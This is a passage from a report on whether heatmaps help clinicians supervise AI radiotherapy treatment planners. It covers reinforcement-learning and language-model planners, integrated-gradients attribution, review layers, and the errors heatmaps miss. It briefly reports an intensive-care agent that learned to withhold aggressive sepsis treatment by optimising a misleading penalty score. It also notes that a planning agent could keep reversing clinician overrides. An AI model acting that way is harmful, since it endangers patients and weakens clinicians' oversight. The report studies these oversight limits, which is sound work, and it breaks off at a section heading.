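# Can clinicians catch unreasonable decisions by AI treatment planners with the help of heatmaps?

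## What does an AI treatment planner do, and who checks its plans?

Radiotherapy treats cancer with high-energy radiation, aimed from many angles so that the dose adds up in the tumour and is spread thinly over the healthy tissue around it. More than half of cancer patients receive it at some point in their illness, according to *Artificial intelligence in radiation treatment planning* (Chow, 2026). The radiation usually comes from a linear accelerator, a machine that moves around the patient while metal leaves open and close to shape the beam. A treatment plan sets out in advance how the machine will move, where the leaves will sit at each angle and how much radiation will pass. Software called a treatment planning system (TPS) computes the plan, guided by a human planner, usually a medical physicist or a dosimetrist (a specialist in radiation dose). An AI treatment planner either guides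 the software in the human's place or produces the plan directly.

### One prostate case, from scan to plan

A man with prostate cancer lies in his treatment position, often with a full bladder and an empty rectum, while a CT scanner images his pelvis. His radiation oncologist, the doctor in charge of the treatment, outlines the tumour on the scan. The outline is then enlarged by a safety margin because the prostate shifts slightly from day to day. The enlarged region is the planning target volume (PTV), which must receive the prescribed dose. The bladder and rectum next to it are organs at risk (OARs), healthy organs whose dose must stay low. *Medical Physics Practice Guideline (MPPG) 11.a* (Xia, Sintay and colleagues, 2021), which sets minimum standards for the American Association of Physicists in Medicine, allows the oncologist to leave the PTV and organ outlines to the planner but requires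 the oncologist to approve them all. The oncologist also writes the prescription, which gives the total dose, the number of sessions, the technique, and any organ dose limits that differ from the clinic's usual ones.

The planner does not pick beam strengths by hand. In inverse planning, he or she describes the dose that the patient should get, and the TPS works backwards to the beams that come closest. Abrar, Sapkota and colleagues (2025), in *Actor Critic with Experience Replay-based automatic treatment planning for prostate cancer*, built a small TPS for prostate cases whose arithmetic is simple enough to set out. Leaving aside a constant factor, the software looks for the beam strengths that make this total as small as possible:

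penalty = U(PTV) + λ(PTV) × O(PTV) + λ(bladder) × O(bladder) + λ(rectum) × O(rectum)

U is the underdose, calculated by squaring the shortfall below the prescribed dose at each point of the target and adding up the results. O is the overdose, calculated the same way from the excess above a threshold. A fixed condition also requires at least 95% of the PTV to receive the prescribed dose. The planner controls three numbers for each structure. The weight λ sets how heavily the structure's overdose counts. The threshold t, a fraction of the prescribed dose, sets where overdose begins. V sets what share of the structure, starting from its hottest part, enters the overdose sum. With three structures, this makes nine treatment planning parameters (TPPs).

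The planner checks what a given setting has produced on a dose-volume histogram (DVH), which has one curve for each structure. The horizontal axis shows dose, and the vertical axis shows the share of the structure's volume that receives at least that dose. Every curve starts at 100%, since the whole structure receives at least zero dose. In a good plan, the PTV curve stays near 100% up to the prescribed dose and then drops steeply, while the rectum curve starts falling at low doses. The rectum limits below come from the scoring system that Abrar and colleagues used, and the patient in the last column is invented.

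| Dose level (share of the prescribed dose) | Share of the rectum that may receive it | Invented patient |
|---|---|---|
| 75.5% | under 55% | 50% |
| 81.2% | under 40% | 38% |
| 88.1% | under 30% | 31% |
| 94.3% | under 20% | 24% |

This man's curve passes at the two lower dose levels and fails at the two higher ones because too much of his rectum lies in the high-dose region. The plan is scored out of nine points, with four for the rectum, four for the bladder and one for keeping the hottest spot in the PTV under 109.6% of the prescribed dose.

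The planner repairs the curve by trial and error. Nobody can tell from a scan that a particular rectum needs a weight of 4 and a threshold of 0.6. The organs touch the target, so protecting one tends to disturb the other, and the best settings vary with the anatomy and even with the planner's starting settings. The planner guesses, lets the TPS solve the problem, looks at the curves, changes a number or two and runs it again. *Towards human-centric intelligent treatment planning for radiation therapy* (Jafar and Jia, 2026) reports that this loop takes hours, and days or longer for complex cases in which the planner and doctor pass the plan back and forth. There is no obvious place to stop because nobody knows what the best possible plan for the patient would look like. The paper cites an analysis of RTOG-0126, a prostate cancer trial, in which 9.1% of patients received plans with a 10% higher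 risk of complications in normal tissue than better planning would have given them.

### AI planners in 2026

One way to automate the loop is reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions, receives a numerical reward for each and gradually shifts towards actions that bring higher rewards. The agent that Abrar and colleagues trained takes 300 numbers as input, 100 points from each of the three DVH curves. It assigns a probability to each of 18 moves, each of which raises or lowers one of the nine parameters by a fixed step. Raising a weight multiplies it by 1.65, and lowering it multiplies it by 0.6. The TPS solves the problem again with the new setting, and the reward is the change in the nine-point score.

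In one test case, the starting plan scored 2, with an overdosed bladder, a partly overdosed rectum and a hot spot in the PTV. The agent lowered the bladder threshold, which raised the score to 4. It then lowered the rectum threshold, which helped the rectum but made the PTV even hotter. Over the next 14 steps it reduced the weights on the two organs, lowered the PTV threshold and raised the PTV weight, until the plan scored 9. Across more than 300 starting plans, the mean score rose from 6.2 to 8.9, and about 93% of the plans reached the maximum score, although the agent had trained on a single patient. These cases are easy by clinical standards, with one target, two organs and a TPS built in the laboratory, and the score covers only nine points on three curves.

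Reinforcement learning has also worked on harder anatomy. Gao, Park and Jia (2024), in *Human-like intelligent automatic treatment planning of head and neck cancer radiation therapy*, connected an agent to Eclipse, a commercial treatment planning system, and entered it in a 2023 planning contest run by the American Association of Medical Dosimetrists. It met every quality requirement and ranked first for speed, at 15 minutes. On 20 past patients, its plans averaged 125 points on the agent's 150-point scale, against 118 for the hospital's plans. The gap probably overstates the agent's advantage, because the agent was trained to score well on that scale, while the hospital's planners were presumably working to their doctors' goals.

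Language-model agents run the same loop but put their reasons in words. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Large Language Model Agents for Fully Automated Radiotherapy Treatment Planning*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 access to a calculator, Eclipse and the history of its earlier attempts, and prompted it to write out its reasoning before each new set of constraints. On 20 past head-and-neck cases, its plans spared the organs about as well as the clinical plans did and had a lower maximum dose (106.5% of the prescribed dose, against 108.8%). When the researchers withheld their notes on sensible numerical ranges and on whether each setting raises or lowers the dose, the average maximum dose around the spinal cord rose from 44.5 to 48.9 gray (the unit of absorbed dose).

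Later studies have mostly broadened the tests. *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* (2026), a review, describes models that optimised cervical cancer plans in about 10 to 16 minutes after seeing five worked examples. In *RadOncGym* (November 2026), Miao, Cheng and colleagues had several language models tune 12 weights for 60 head-and-neck patients, with at most three full solver runs per plan. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cut the average breach of the clinical limits by 0.61 gray compared with leaving every weight at 1. The best conventional search method cut it by 0.23 gray with the same allowance of runs. The study used a research solver with fixed beam angles, so the results reflect tuning skill and leave open whether a clinic could deliver the plans.

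The remaining approach works without the loop. In *AI End-to-End Radiation Treatment Planning Under One Second*, Arberet, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a chain of neural networks on more than 10,000 prostate cases to turn the CT scan and outlines into the movements of the machine's leaves in a single pass. On 62 validation cases, the plans were no worse than Eclipse plans within margins the team had set, which were 1.5 gray for most measures. However, the parts of the bladder and rectum that received the highest doses got about 1 gray more than in the Eclipse plans.

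*Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* (2026), a review from July, describes clinical use of AI planning as still limited and reliant on simple methods, with the more advanced ones confined to the large academic centres that built them. Chow considers automatic outlining and knowledge-based planning the most mature tools. Knowledge-based planning uses past plans to estimate what dose is achievable for a new patient.

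King's College London's *AI tool for radiotherapy shows promise in global effort* (2026) reports early findings from ARCHERY, a trial with more than 1,000 patients in India, South Africa, Jordan and Malaysia. The trial's software, which draws the outlines and sets the beams, planned to a high standard in over 95% of cervical and 85% of prostate cases. ecancer's *Real-time AI-based radiotherapy planning for nasopharyngeal carcinoma* (2026) describes a system that predicts a suitable dose and then optimises towards it automatically. One centre used it for 242 consecutive patients, of whom 237 completed the process. A senior oncologist approved the plans for 225 of those 237 (94.9%) without manual editing, after an average of 6.5 minutes from outlining to final dose. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether the oncologist let through any faulty plans.

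### Who reviews a plan

Xia and colleagues recommend several layers of checking, to catch errors as early as possible. The planner first checks his or her own work, confirming that the patient, scan and side of the body are right, the outlines are plausible, and the DVH values are within the clinical limits. A qualified medical physicist, or a colleague under the physicist's supervision, then reviews the plan and the chart. A radiation therapist, one of the staff who deliver the treatment, checks again before the first session. The oncologist is involved throughout, setting the goals, agreeing a compromise when the planner cannot meet them, and taking ultimate responsibility for the quality of the accepted plan.

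The physicist's check can include a great many items. Schofield, Conroy and colleagues (2023), in *AAPM task group report 275.S*, surveyed 1,370 practitioners in the United States and Canada about 151 possible items in the initial plan check alone, and found that practice varied widely. About 67% of respondents at academic clinics checked whether a plan followed clinical trial guidelines where relevant, compared with 51% elsewhere.

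Most of these checks test integrity, such as whether the schedule matches the prescription and whether the data transferred correctly. Xia and colleagues state that their guideline does not cover how to reach the best plan quality. Whether the rectum would receive too much radiation for the sake of the target is a clinical judgement, which falls to the physician in the usual division of labour that Jafar and Jia describe. The oncologist would therefore be mainly responsible for catching an AI planner's poor trade-offs, with less of a checklist to help.

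### What makes a planning decision unreasonable

An unreasonable decision is a planning step, or a finished plan, that a competent clinician with full information would not accept for this patient. If a plan fails all four limits for the rectum, the obvious remedy is to lower the rectum threshold. Abrar and colleagues class raising the threshold or cutting the rectum's weight as non-reasonable, because either move weakens the protection of an organ that is already getting too much radiation. In five such cases, their agent gave these moves probabilities several orders of magnitude below that of the leading move. An older, related agent barely distinguished good moves from bad, and the two moves it rated most probable had opposite effects on the rectum.

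The patient's current curves matter as much as the step itself in judging whether the step is reasonable. Cutting the rectum's weight was sensible in the 16-step case above because by then the rectum was safe and the PTV was getting too much dose. A poor result also doesn't prove that a step was unreasonable. In a robustness test, Abrar and colleagues altered the older agent's input too slightly for the naked eye to see, and the agent switched to raising the rectum's weight on a plan that was overdosing the rectum. Most planners would approve of that step, but the score fell from 3 to 2.26.

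A finished plan can be unreasonable even if every DVH value passes, because the curves show how much of an organ receives a dose but not where. *Intelligent Inverse Treatment Planning via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) acknowledges this limitation in its own planner, which takes DVHs as input, and notes that doctors often look at the position of hot and cold spots. For example, a hot spot at 108% of the prescribed dose satisfies the PTV limit whether it is in the middle of the prostate or against the wall of the rectum, but an oncologist might well refuse the plan if it is against the rectum.

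Or suppose the man had pelvic radiotherapy ten years ago. Xia and colleagues single out re-treatment as a case where the oncologist should set limits for the individual patient. An agent working to the standard limits could score 9 out of 9 on a plan that his rectum cannot tolerate, because its 300 input numbers include nothing about the earlier radiotherapy.

A doctor's disagreement with a plan does not by itself make the plan unreasonable. Jafar and Jia point out that a doctor may reject a plan that meets every guideline simply because they prefer a different balance between organs. At one hospital in the nasopharyngeal study, human planners protected organs even when this somewhat reduced target coverage, while the AI put coverage first, and a competent clinician could accept either approach.

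### Checking steps and checking plans

Almost all the reviewing described so far is plan-level review, in which the reviewer sees the finished plan and its curves. The physicist and the oncologist have never had to watch the dozens of adjustments a human planner makes, but the planner saw each one and its effect. When an agent makes the adjustments instead, no person sees them unless someone reviews the steps.

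Step-level review means checking each change as the agent proposes it. *An Evidence-Driven Multi-Agent Compound AI System for Head and Neck Proton Radiotherapy* (2026) builds this into its planning agent. Given a broad instruction, the agent compares the current plan with earlier attempts, picks one as a reference, recommends adjustments and asks the user to confirm them before anything changes. A precise command, such as a new limit for a named organ, goes through directly. Reviewing every step takes a lot of attention, and the 16-step prostate case would have needed 16 confirmations. A reviewer who saw only the second step, which made the PTV hotter, might also have stopped a run that ended with full marks. Heatmaps, which colour each input by how much it raised or lowered the model's output, can help with review at this level. Abrar, Jia and Chi (2025) produced them for the prostate agent's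 decisions in *New Insights into Automatic Treatment Planning for Cancer Radiotherapy*.

A one-pass planner has no intermediate steps for a clinician to confirm or a heatmap to highlight. Arberet and colleagues added a control, so far only partly explored, that lets a user ask for more sparing of the bladder or rectum and get another complete plan about a second later. The clinician can then compare finished plans side by side, but is still checking whole plans rather than individual steps.

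## How is a heatmap of a planner's decision made, and what would a clinician do with it?

A heatmap of a planning decision shows how the probability that the prostate agent gave to one of its 18 moves, such as lowering the rectum threshold, is divided among the inputs. Abrar and colleagues made their heatmaps by applying an existing attribution method to an agent they had already trained. The method leaves the agent unchanged and needs only access to its internal calculations.

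Besides the DVH points, the agent's inputs include 64 numbers that its network carries over from the previous step as a memory. It needs this memory because the curves are the only outside information it receives. It isn't given the current values of the nine parameters or the plan's score, so the current curves alone may not be enough to decide what to do next. The researchers calculated attributions for the memory too, but clinicians can interpret only the DVH part, which limits what they can learn from the heatmap.

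### Dividing a probability among the inputs

The simplest way to measure an input's influence is to change it very slightly and see how far the probability moves. This rate of change, the gradient, misleads when the agent is almost certain. If a move already has a probability of 99%, small changes to the rectum curve barely affect it, and the gradient would suggest that the rectum hardly mattered. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, avoided this problem with a method they named integrated gradients. It starts from a reference input, which stands for the absence of information, moves in a straight line to the actual input and adds up the gradients along the way. The attribution for input number i is:

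attribution(i) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

F is the probability of the move in question, x is the actual input and x′ is the reference input. The number α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the actual input, so x′ + α(x − x′) is a point on the line between them. The integral gives the average gradient along that line. Multiplying it by the change in input i from its reference value gives that input's contribution. In practice, the integral is approximated by averaging the gradient at many points on the line.

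The contributions always add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the output for the actual input and the output for the reference input. This property is called completeness. In an invented example, the agent gives "lower the rectum threshold" a probability of 0.80 for a certain plan and 0.06, or about one in 18, for the reference input. The contributions must then add up to 0.74, perhaps 0.52 from the rectum curve, 0.05 from the bladder curve, −0.03 from the PTV curve and 0.20 from the memory. A negative contribution means that the input made the move less likely.

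Completeness fixes the total, but how that total is divided among the inputs depends on the reference. For example, suppose a model has two inputs and computes F = x₁ × x₂, and the actual input is (0.6, 0.5), so F = 0.30. The gradient for x₁ is x₂, and the gradient for x₂ is x₁. If the reference is (0, 0), x₂ rises from 0 to 0.5 along the path and averages 0.25, while x₁ averages 0.30. If the reference is (0, 0.2), x₂ starts higher and averages 0.35.

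| Reference input | Attribution to x₁ | Attribution to x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 | 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15 | 0.30 |
| (0, 0.2) | 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.21 | 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.09 | 0.30 |

F is zero at both references, so both rows add up to 0.30. If x₁ were a point on the rectum curve and x₂ a point on the bladder curve, one heatmap would colour them equally and the other would colour the rectum more than twice as strongly as the bladder, for the same model and the same plan. Both calculations are correct, but they measure the change from different references, and someone has to decide which reference makes sense.

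For images, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an all-black picture as the baseline. Abrar and colleagues set every DVH and memory value to zero. A DVH of zeros describes a patient who receives no radiation, which spares the rectum but leaves the tumour untreated. Abrar and colleagues defend the choice as a complete absence of planning signal that lets them compare versions of the agent fairly. They also concede that it becomes less neutral as training goes on. Early in training, the agent responds to the zeros with nearly equal probabilities for all 18 moves, while later versions favour some of them.

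To test how much the choice of reference values mattered, the researchers raised the values for the two organs from zero to 0.005 and then to 0.01, and compared the new DVH heatmaps with the originals using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of numbers have the same pattern and 0 when the patterns are unrelated. For every type of move, the average similarity was at least 0.97 with the smaller shift and at least 0.88 with the larger one. The researchers conclude that the heatmaps are robust. That holds for small shifts, but 0.01 is only 1% of an organ's volume, and a reference such as a typical acceptable plan would be much further from zero.

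*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) recommends choosing a reference on the model's decision boundary, where the model is undecided between outputs. For a planning agent, that would be a plan on which it has no clear preference among the moves. Abrar and colleagues cite this work as a possible way to find a better reference, but leave that for future research.

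### Six versions of one agent

To see how the heatmaps change as an agent gets better at planning, Abrar and colleagues saved six versions of the prostate agent from a single training run, the earliest after 100,000 training steps and the latest after 200,000. Each version planned treatment five times for each of 39 patients whose starting plans scored below the full nine points, which gave 195 plans per version. They repeated each case because the agent draws its moves at random according to their probabilities, so it can make different moves each time it plans for the same patient.

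| Training steps | Mean final score (out of 9) | Plans with the full score (out of 195) | Mean planning steps, full-score plans | Fewest steps that could have reached the same settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 8.75 | 143 | 22.4 | 15.0 |
| 120,500 | 8.90 | 176 | 18.0 | 13.0 |
| 140,000 | 8.98 | 190 | 16.0 | 13.0 |
| 160,000 | 8.99 | 191 | 13.7 | 11.1 |
| 180,000 | 8.93 | 177 | 12.2 | 9.4 |
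| 200,000 | 8.98 | 185 | 14.0 | 9.1 |

All six versions ended close to the maximum score on average, but they differed in reliability and speed. The 100,000-step version reached the full score in 73% of its plans, compared with 98% for the 160,000-step version. The last column counts the adjustments the agent would have needed if it had moved each parameter straight to its final value. The earliest version made about seven more adjustments than that because it raised parameters and then lowered them again, or the reverse. The 160,000-step version made fewer than three extra adjustments.

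The later versions also settled on a simpler strategy, mostly raising the PTV weight and leaving many other parameters at their starting values. Only the relative weights matter, so raising the PTV weight has much the same effect as lowering the bladder and rectum weights together. The two most-trained versions relied on this so heavily that they reached the full score less often than the 160,000-step version, which still adjusted the organ weights individually when a case required it.

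The heatmaps changed as the agent's planning did. The researchers illustrate this with a plan that gives the rectum too much dose. In an untrained agent, the rectum curve is green, meaning it contributes nothing to the agent's preferred move. In later versions it turns red, meaning the overdosed rectum makes that move more likely. Because one plan could be unrepresentative, they also averaged the heatmaps for a single move, reducing the rectum's weight, over 78 plans per version. In the early versions, the red lay mostly on the PTV curve, in plans where the PTV had a hot tail. In the later ones it also spread to the bladder curve, in plans where the bladder was close to its limits. This fits what the move does, since reducing the rectum's weight gives the TPS more room to protect the PTV and bladder.

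The researchers then checked whether the move worked. At steps where the PTV and one organ both broke their limits, cutting the other organ's weight reduced both violations in 76% to 80% of cases for the three most-trained versions of the agent, so the strategy was usually sound.

They also tested how closely the heatmaps matched the results of the moves in general. For each step and each of the 18 moves, they added up the attributions along each curve, which gave one number each for the PTV, bladder and rectum. They then calculated the cosine similarity between these three numbers and the amounts by which the move reduced each structure's dose violations. Moves with a higher probability counted for more in the average. For example, if a heatmap is red only on the rectum, and the move cuts the rectum's violations by 4 percentage points but adds 3 to the bladder's, the similarity is 0.8. It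 would be 1 if the bladder's violations had stayed the same, and negative if the rectum's had increased.

The averages ranged from 0.25 to 0.5, with the three most-trained versions at about 0.5. Unrelated sets of numbers would average around zero, so the heatmaps carry some information about what the moves achieve. Even at 0.5, though, the coloured structure and the structure that benefited differed on many steps. The match was much weaker when the researchers used changes in the nine-point score instead of changes in dose violations, with no version exceeding about 0.2. They reasonably prefer the violation measure because a step can shrink an excess without bringing it under the limit, which leaves the score unchanged. They also treat the higher similarity as a sign that the violation measure reflects the agent's decisions better, which is a bit circular.

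Versions with higher similarity needed fewer planning steps, which the researchers take as evidence that recognising violations makes an agent efficient. The correlation comes from six versions from one training run on one patient. Similarity and speed both tended to improve with training, so they would be correlated even if neither caused the other.

The later versions were also more decisive. The entropy of their move probabilities, which is zero when one move has all the probability and about 2.9 when all 18 moves are equally likely, fell from about 0.6 to 0.3. If only two moves had any probability, that would be a change from a 71–29 split to a 91–9 split. For a clinician, this would mean that the agent usually has one clear proposal at each step.

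In a separate experiment, the researchers fed the agent artificial curves covering all eight combinations of the PTV, bladder and rectum being either fully in violation or fully spared, and recorded its memory after each of ten repetitions. The memory states formed separate clusters for the different combinations, which suggests that the memory stores which structures have been over their limits.

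### The proposed interface

The paper's discussion has two sentences about showing these heatmaps to clinicians. Abrar and colleagues suggest a user interface that displays them during planning, so that human planners could intervene when they notice an unreasonable decision. They add that a clinician who wants to restrict the dose to one organ could use the heatmaps to find the most effective moves. They did not build the interface, and no clinician looked at a heatmap in the study, so how a session would go has to be inferred from how the agent operates.

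For the man whose rectum curve passes at the two lower dose levels and fails at the two higher ones, the agent proposes lowering the rectum threshold. The screen shows his three DVH curves with each point coloured by its attribution. If the agent is responding to the failed limits, the red should be concentrated at the high-dose end of the rectum curve. The clinician can then check whether the red part of the curve has a problem and whether the proposed change would improve it. Here both are true, so the clinician accepts. The TPS multiplies the threshold by 0.6, solves the optimisation problem again and displays the new curves with the agent's next proposal.

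Suppose the agent instead proposes cutting the rectum's weight, and the heatmap is red on the high-dose tail of the PTV curve. The clinician can see that the proposal comes from a hot spot in the target. But the cut would weaken protection for a rectum that is still over its limits, so the clinician overrides it by picking another of the 18 moves or entering a value directly. The TPS replans with the clinician's setting, and the agent continues from the new curves.

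An override might not last, however. The agent doesn't receive the parameter values, and its input doesn't show which changes the clinician made. If the new curves score badly on the nine-point scale, the agent could propose undoing the change on the next step. A working interface would need a way to lock a parameter, or the clinician might have to reject the same proposal repeatedly.

The names of the moves could also mislead clinicians. "Raise the PTV weight" sounds like a decision about the tumour, but it also lowers the relative protection of both organs. A clinician who wanted to protect the rectum would have to know this to see that the proposed move threatens it. In the test of different reference inputs, raising the PTV weight was the leading move of the 160,000-step version at 331 of 606 steps.

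The proposal mentions both clinicians and planners but doesn't specify who would review the heatmaps. A dosimetrist is used to weights and thresholds and could judge each move quickly, but relying on one would keep much of the human planning role that the agent was supposed to replace. Judging single moves would be a new task for an oncologist.

For the reverse use, the clinician starts with the organ. Suppose the oncologist wants the dose to the man's rectum as low as possible. The software could calculate a heatmap for each of the 18 moves, add up the attributions along the rectum curve in each, and rank the moves by the total. The planner would then try the top move first instead of guessing. The ranking would show how strongly the rectum curve makes the agent favour each move, not how much the move would lower the rectum dose. The similarity of about 0.5 suggests that the two are related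 but far from interchangeable.

A more direct way to find the best move is to have the TPS try all 18 and compare the resulting curves. This is feasible with a small laboratory TPS, since the similarity calculation already required the effect of every move at every step. The ranking would be more useful with a clinical system, where each run can take much longer.

### Earlier ways of explaining treatment agents

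Abrar and colleagues describe their study as the first to apply explainable AI to automatic treatment planning. It may be the first to use attribution methods, but Shen, Chen and Jia had already made a planning agent interpretable by other means in *Towards Interpretable Intelligent Automatic Treatment Planning in Radiotherapy* (2021). Their agent used one network to pick the anatomical structure that needed attention, another to pick which of the structure's parameters to change, and a third to pick the adjustment, so an observer could see what the agent was working on without a heatmap. The agent averaged 8.62 out of 9 on 59 prostate cases, and the researchers found that its choices generally agreed with human experience.

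Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021) took a similar approach in *An Interpretable Planning Bot for Pancreas Stereotactic Body Radiation Therapy*, which covers a technique that delivers high doses in a few sessions. They described the state of each plan with features drawn from human planners' experience and limited the agent to moves that planners commonly make. This let them map which moves the agent had learned to value in each situation. Separate training sessions produced consistent maps, and all 24 plans in the validation set met the clinical constraints. In both studies, the researchers examined the agent's general habits after training. This can show that an agent is usually sensible, but a clinician supervising a live plan needs to spot the occasional unreasonable step.

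The closest thing to the proposed interface came from outside radiotherapy. *Why?* (Mishra, Soni and colleagues, 2021) presents PolicyExplainer, an interactive display for people with no training in reinforcement learning. Users could ask why the agent chose an action, why it didn't choose another and when it generally takes a given action. One of the test agents recommended drugs for HIV patients. It used six measurements, such as the numbers of infected and uninfected immune cells and the amount of free virus, to choose one of two types of drug, both or neither.

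PolicyExplainer gets its answers from a decision tree, a flowchart of threshold tests that the researchers fitted to the agent's choices until it matched them at least 99% of the time. To explain why the agent withheld drugs from a patient, the software follows that patient's path through the tree and lists the conditions along it, for example that the amount of virus is below a certain value. For a "why not" question, it finds the most similar patient for whom the agent would have chosen the user's preferred action and shows both patients' conditions side by side. For a "when" question, it shows the three most common paths to the action.

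A clinician who disagrees with a planning step would ask why the agent didn't choose a different move, and a single heatmap doesn't answer that. Integrated gradients could be adapted to answer it by subtracting the attributions for the clinician's move from those for the agent's, point by point. The result would show which parts of the DVH favoured the agent's choice over the clinician's.

Mishra and colleagues tested their display against text explanations of the same kinds of decisions with ten computer science graduate students, using examples from a simple taxi game. All ten rated the visual version 6 or 7 out of 7 for being easy to understand and for increasing their trust in the agent. The text version scored much lower, and several students gave up on it because the sentences were so long. The students then explored the other agents freely, including a robot that carried one box at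 a time although it had room for two. All ten said the explanations helped them understand this odd behaviour.

Three HIV researchers also tried the drug agent and found the display easy to use. One asked whether the agent could adapt to a physician's response, which it couldn't. The study measured understanding and trust but didn't test whether users would notice a bad recommendation.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers and sorts explanations by whether they concern an agent's overall policy, a sequence of its actions or a single choice. A heatmap of one planning step explains a single choice. PolicyExplainer also summarises the overall policy and lets users follow the agent from any starting point to its goal. This would be useful in planning, where a step can look bad in isolation and still lead to a good plan. Saulières also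 reports that few methods produce counterfactual explanations, which identify what would have to change in the input for the agent to act differently.

### Developments since the proposal

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a prototype of the heatmap interface or a trial of one with clinicians. *Maximizing impact of explainable artificial intelligence in radiotherapy*, a 2026 review, found that radiotherapy research on AI explanations in general seldom includes an evaluation tailored to their intended users.

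Jafar and Jia argue that AI planning tools lack a smooth way for physicians to give feedback. They propose a system in which the physician reviews a complete plan and tells the software what to change. They would use explainable AI in the module that judges plan quality, rather than in the one that adjusts the parameters. The physician would see why the software rated a plan as good, and would still have the final say.

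*Human-like AI-based Auto-Field-in-Field Whole-Brain Radiotherapy Treatment Planning* (Jafar, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a working version of the feedback channel. A neural network chooses the settings for an automatic planning algorithm inside RayStation, a commercial treatment planning system. The physician then comments on the plan out loud, and a speech recogniser and OpenAI's GPT-4o turn the comments into structured planning instructions. The physician can correct the plan without knowing anything about weights or thresholds, but isn't told why the software chose its settings.

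Abrar, Jia and Chi themselves have moved towards planning without a human in the loop. In *A Machine-to-Machine Knowledge-Guided LLM Agent for Generalizable Radiotherapy Treatment Planning* (2026), they took the final parameter values from 20 successful plans by the prostate agent and put them in the instructions for GPT-4o, which then did the planning. They left out human advice to avoid introducing human bias. GPT-4o reached the full score in all 30 test plans, which covered simple prostate cases, prostate cases with four organs at risk, and ten different starting points for one liver patient. It averaged about two steps for the simple prostate cases, four for the harder ones and five for the liver. Without the 20 examples, it often raised all the weights to extreme values and averaged only 2.2 out of 4 on the liver plans.

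Abrar and colleagues use heatmaps differently in this newer work, citing the attribution results as evidence that the prostate agent's strategy is sound enough to pass on to another AI system. A clinician could supervise a plan that takes two to five steps much more quickly than one that takes 14. However, the same kind of heatmap isn't available for GPT-4o, because integrated gradients require access to a network's internal calculations, which OpenAI doesn't release for this model.

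## Which errors would a heatmap show, and how can it mislead?

A clinician using the proposed interface would see three coloured DVH curves and the name of a move. They could spot a bad decision from this display only if the mistake visibly changes the curves or their colours. Mistakes can enter at any point from the outlines, which exist before the agent starts, to the scoring rule it learned from, and several of them would not be visible.

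### An adjustment driven by the wrong organ

Suppose a plan overdoses the rectum while the bladder is well within its limits, and the agent proposes lowering the bladder threshold. The heatmap is red along the bladder curve, so the clinician can see that the agent is reacting to an organ without a problem. A heatmap shows this kind of error better than any other, but the clinician hardly needs the colours, because the plain curves and the name of the move already show the error. The proposal may not even be an error. When Abrar and colleagues tested the agent on five plans that failed all four rectum limits, lowering the bladder threshold was one of its runner-up moves, and they classed those moves as either reasonable or unclear in their effects.

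The colours add more when the move is right but the reason is wrong. For example, the agent may propose lowering the rectum threshold, which this plan needs, while the red is on the PTV curve. A clinician who saw only the move would accept it, and accepting is still correct. But an agent that lowers the rectum threshold because of something in the PTV might do the same for a patient whose plan doesn't need it, so the clinician has a reason to watch the next few steps more closely.

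### Errors that never reach the curves

Suppose someone entered a safety margin of 3 mm where the clinic uses 7 mm. For a round prostate with a radius of 25 mm, this shrinks the PTV by a third, from about 137 to 92 cubic centimetres. The TPS still ensures that 95% of whatever region it is given gets the prescribed dose, so the PTV curve looks normal. The bladder and rectum curves probably improve, because less of each organ now lies inside or next to the target. The agent may well reach nine points sooner than usual, with heatmaps that look like those of any easy case. But on days when the prostate shifts by 5 mm, part of it moves out of the region the plan was designed to cover.

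A margin that is too wide is more likely to show up on the heatmap. The PTV then overlaps more of the rectum, the rectum's dose curve exceeds its limits, and the agent spends many steps trying to cover the PTV while sparing the rectum. The heatmap would correctly be red on the rectum. A clinician might look for the cause, but the colours would be the same for a man whose rectum lies very close to his prostate.

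Hot spots are a problem for a different reason, because a DVH doesn't record where they are. Two plans, one with a 108% hot spot in the middle of the prostate and the other with it against the rectal wall, can give the agent identical inputs if their organ curves also match. If the agent's memory is the same too, it gives every move the same probability in both cases, and the two heatmaps are identical. A better attribution method wouldn't help, because the input doesn't contain the difference between the plans.

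In practice, a hot spot beside the rectum would usually spill over and slightly raise the tail of the rectum curve. This doesn't affect the score, because the scoring rule's highest dose level for the rectum is 94.3% of the prescription. A patch of rectal wall at 95% therefore counts the same as one at 108%. Cold spots are a similar problem, because the TPS allows 5% of the PTV to fall below the prescribed dose. For the 137-cubic-centimetre target, that is almost 7 cubic centimetres, which could be scattered around the edge or sit in one lump over the tumour. The clinician has to look at the dose on the CT slices to see which.

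### A scoring rule that doesn't fit the patient

The man who had pelvic radiotherapy ten years ago is an example. Suppose his oncologist wants no more than 10% of his rectum to receive 94.3% of the prescribed dose, but the agent's standard limit is 20%. A plan that gives this dose to 18% of his rectum would pass, and the heatmap may not highlight the rectum at any of the steps leading up to that plan. The heatmap would be accurate and the agent would be working properly, but the plan would still be unreasonable for this patient.

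Abrar and colleagues acknowledge that what the agent learns depends on its reward, and that dose standards vary between institutions and tumour sites. They suggest training on limits stricter than the clinical ones, and training a single network on several scoring rules. This might help with differences between hospitals, but it would do less to protect an individual patient's rectum unless the agent was also given his limits.

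*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) describes a more alarming example from intensive care. Researchers trained an agent on hospital records to treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and penalised it for high or rising organ-failure scores. The agent learned to recommend less aggressive treatment for the sickest patients. One explanation is that doctors had treated nearly all the severe cases aggressively, and those patients had high scores anyway. Aggressive treatment was therefore followed by penalties, and the records had no untreated severe cases to show that the alternative was worse. A heatmap of this agent's decisions might well have highlighted the organ-failure score, which a doctor would also look at first, even though the recommendation was dangerous.

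### Decisions that come from memory

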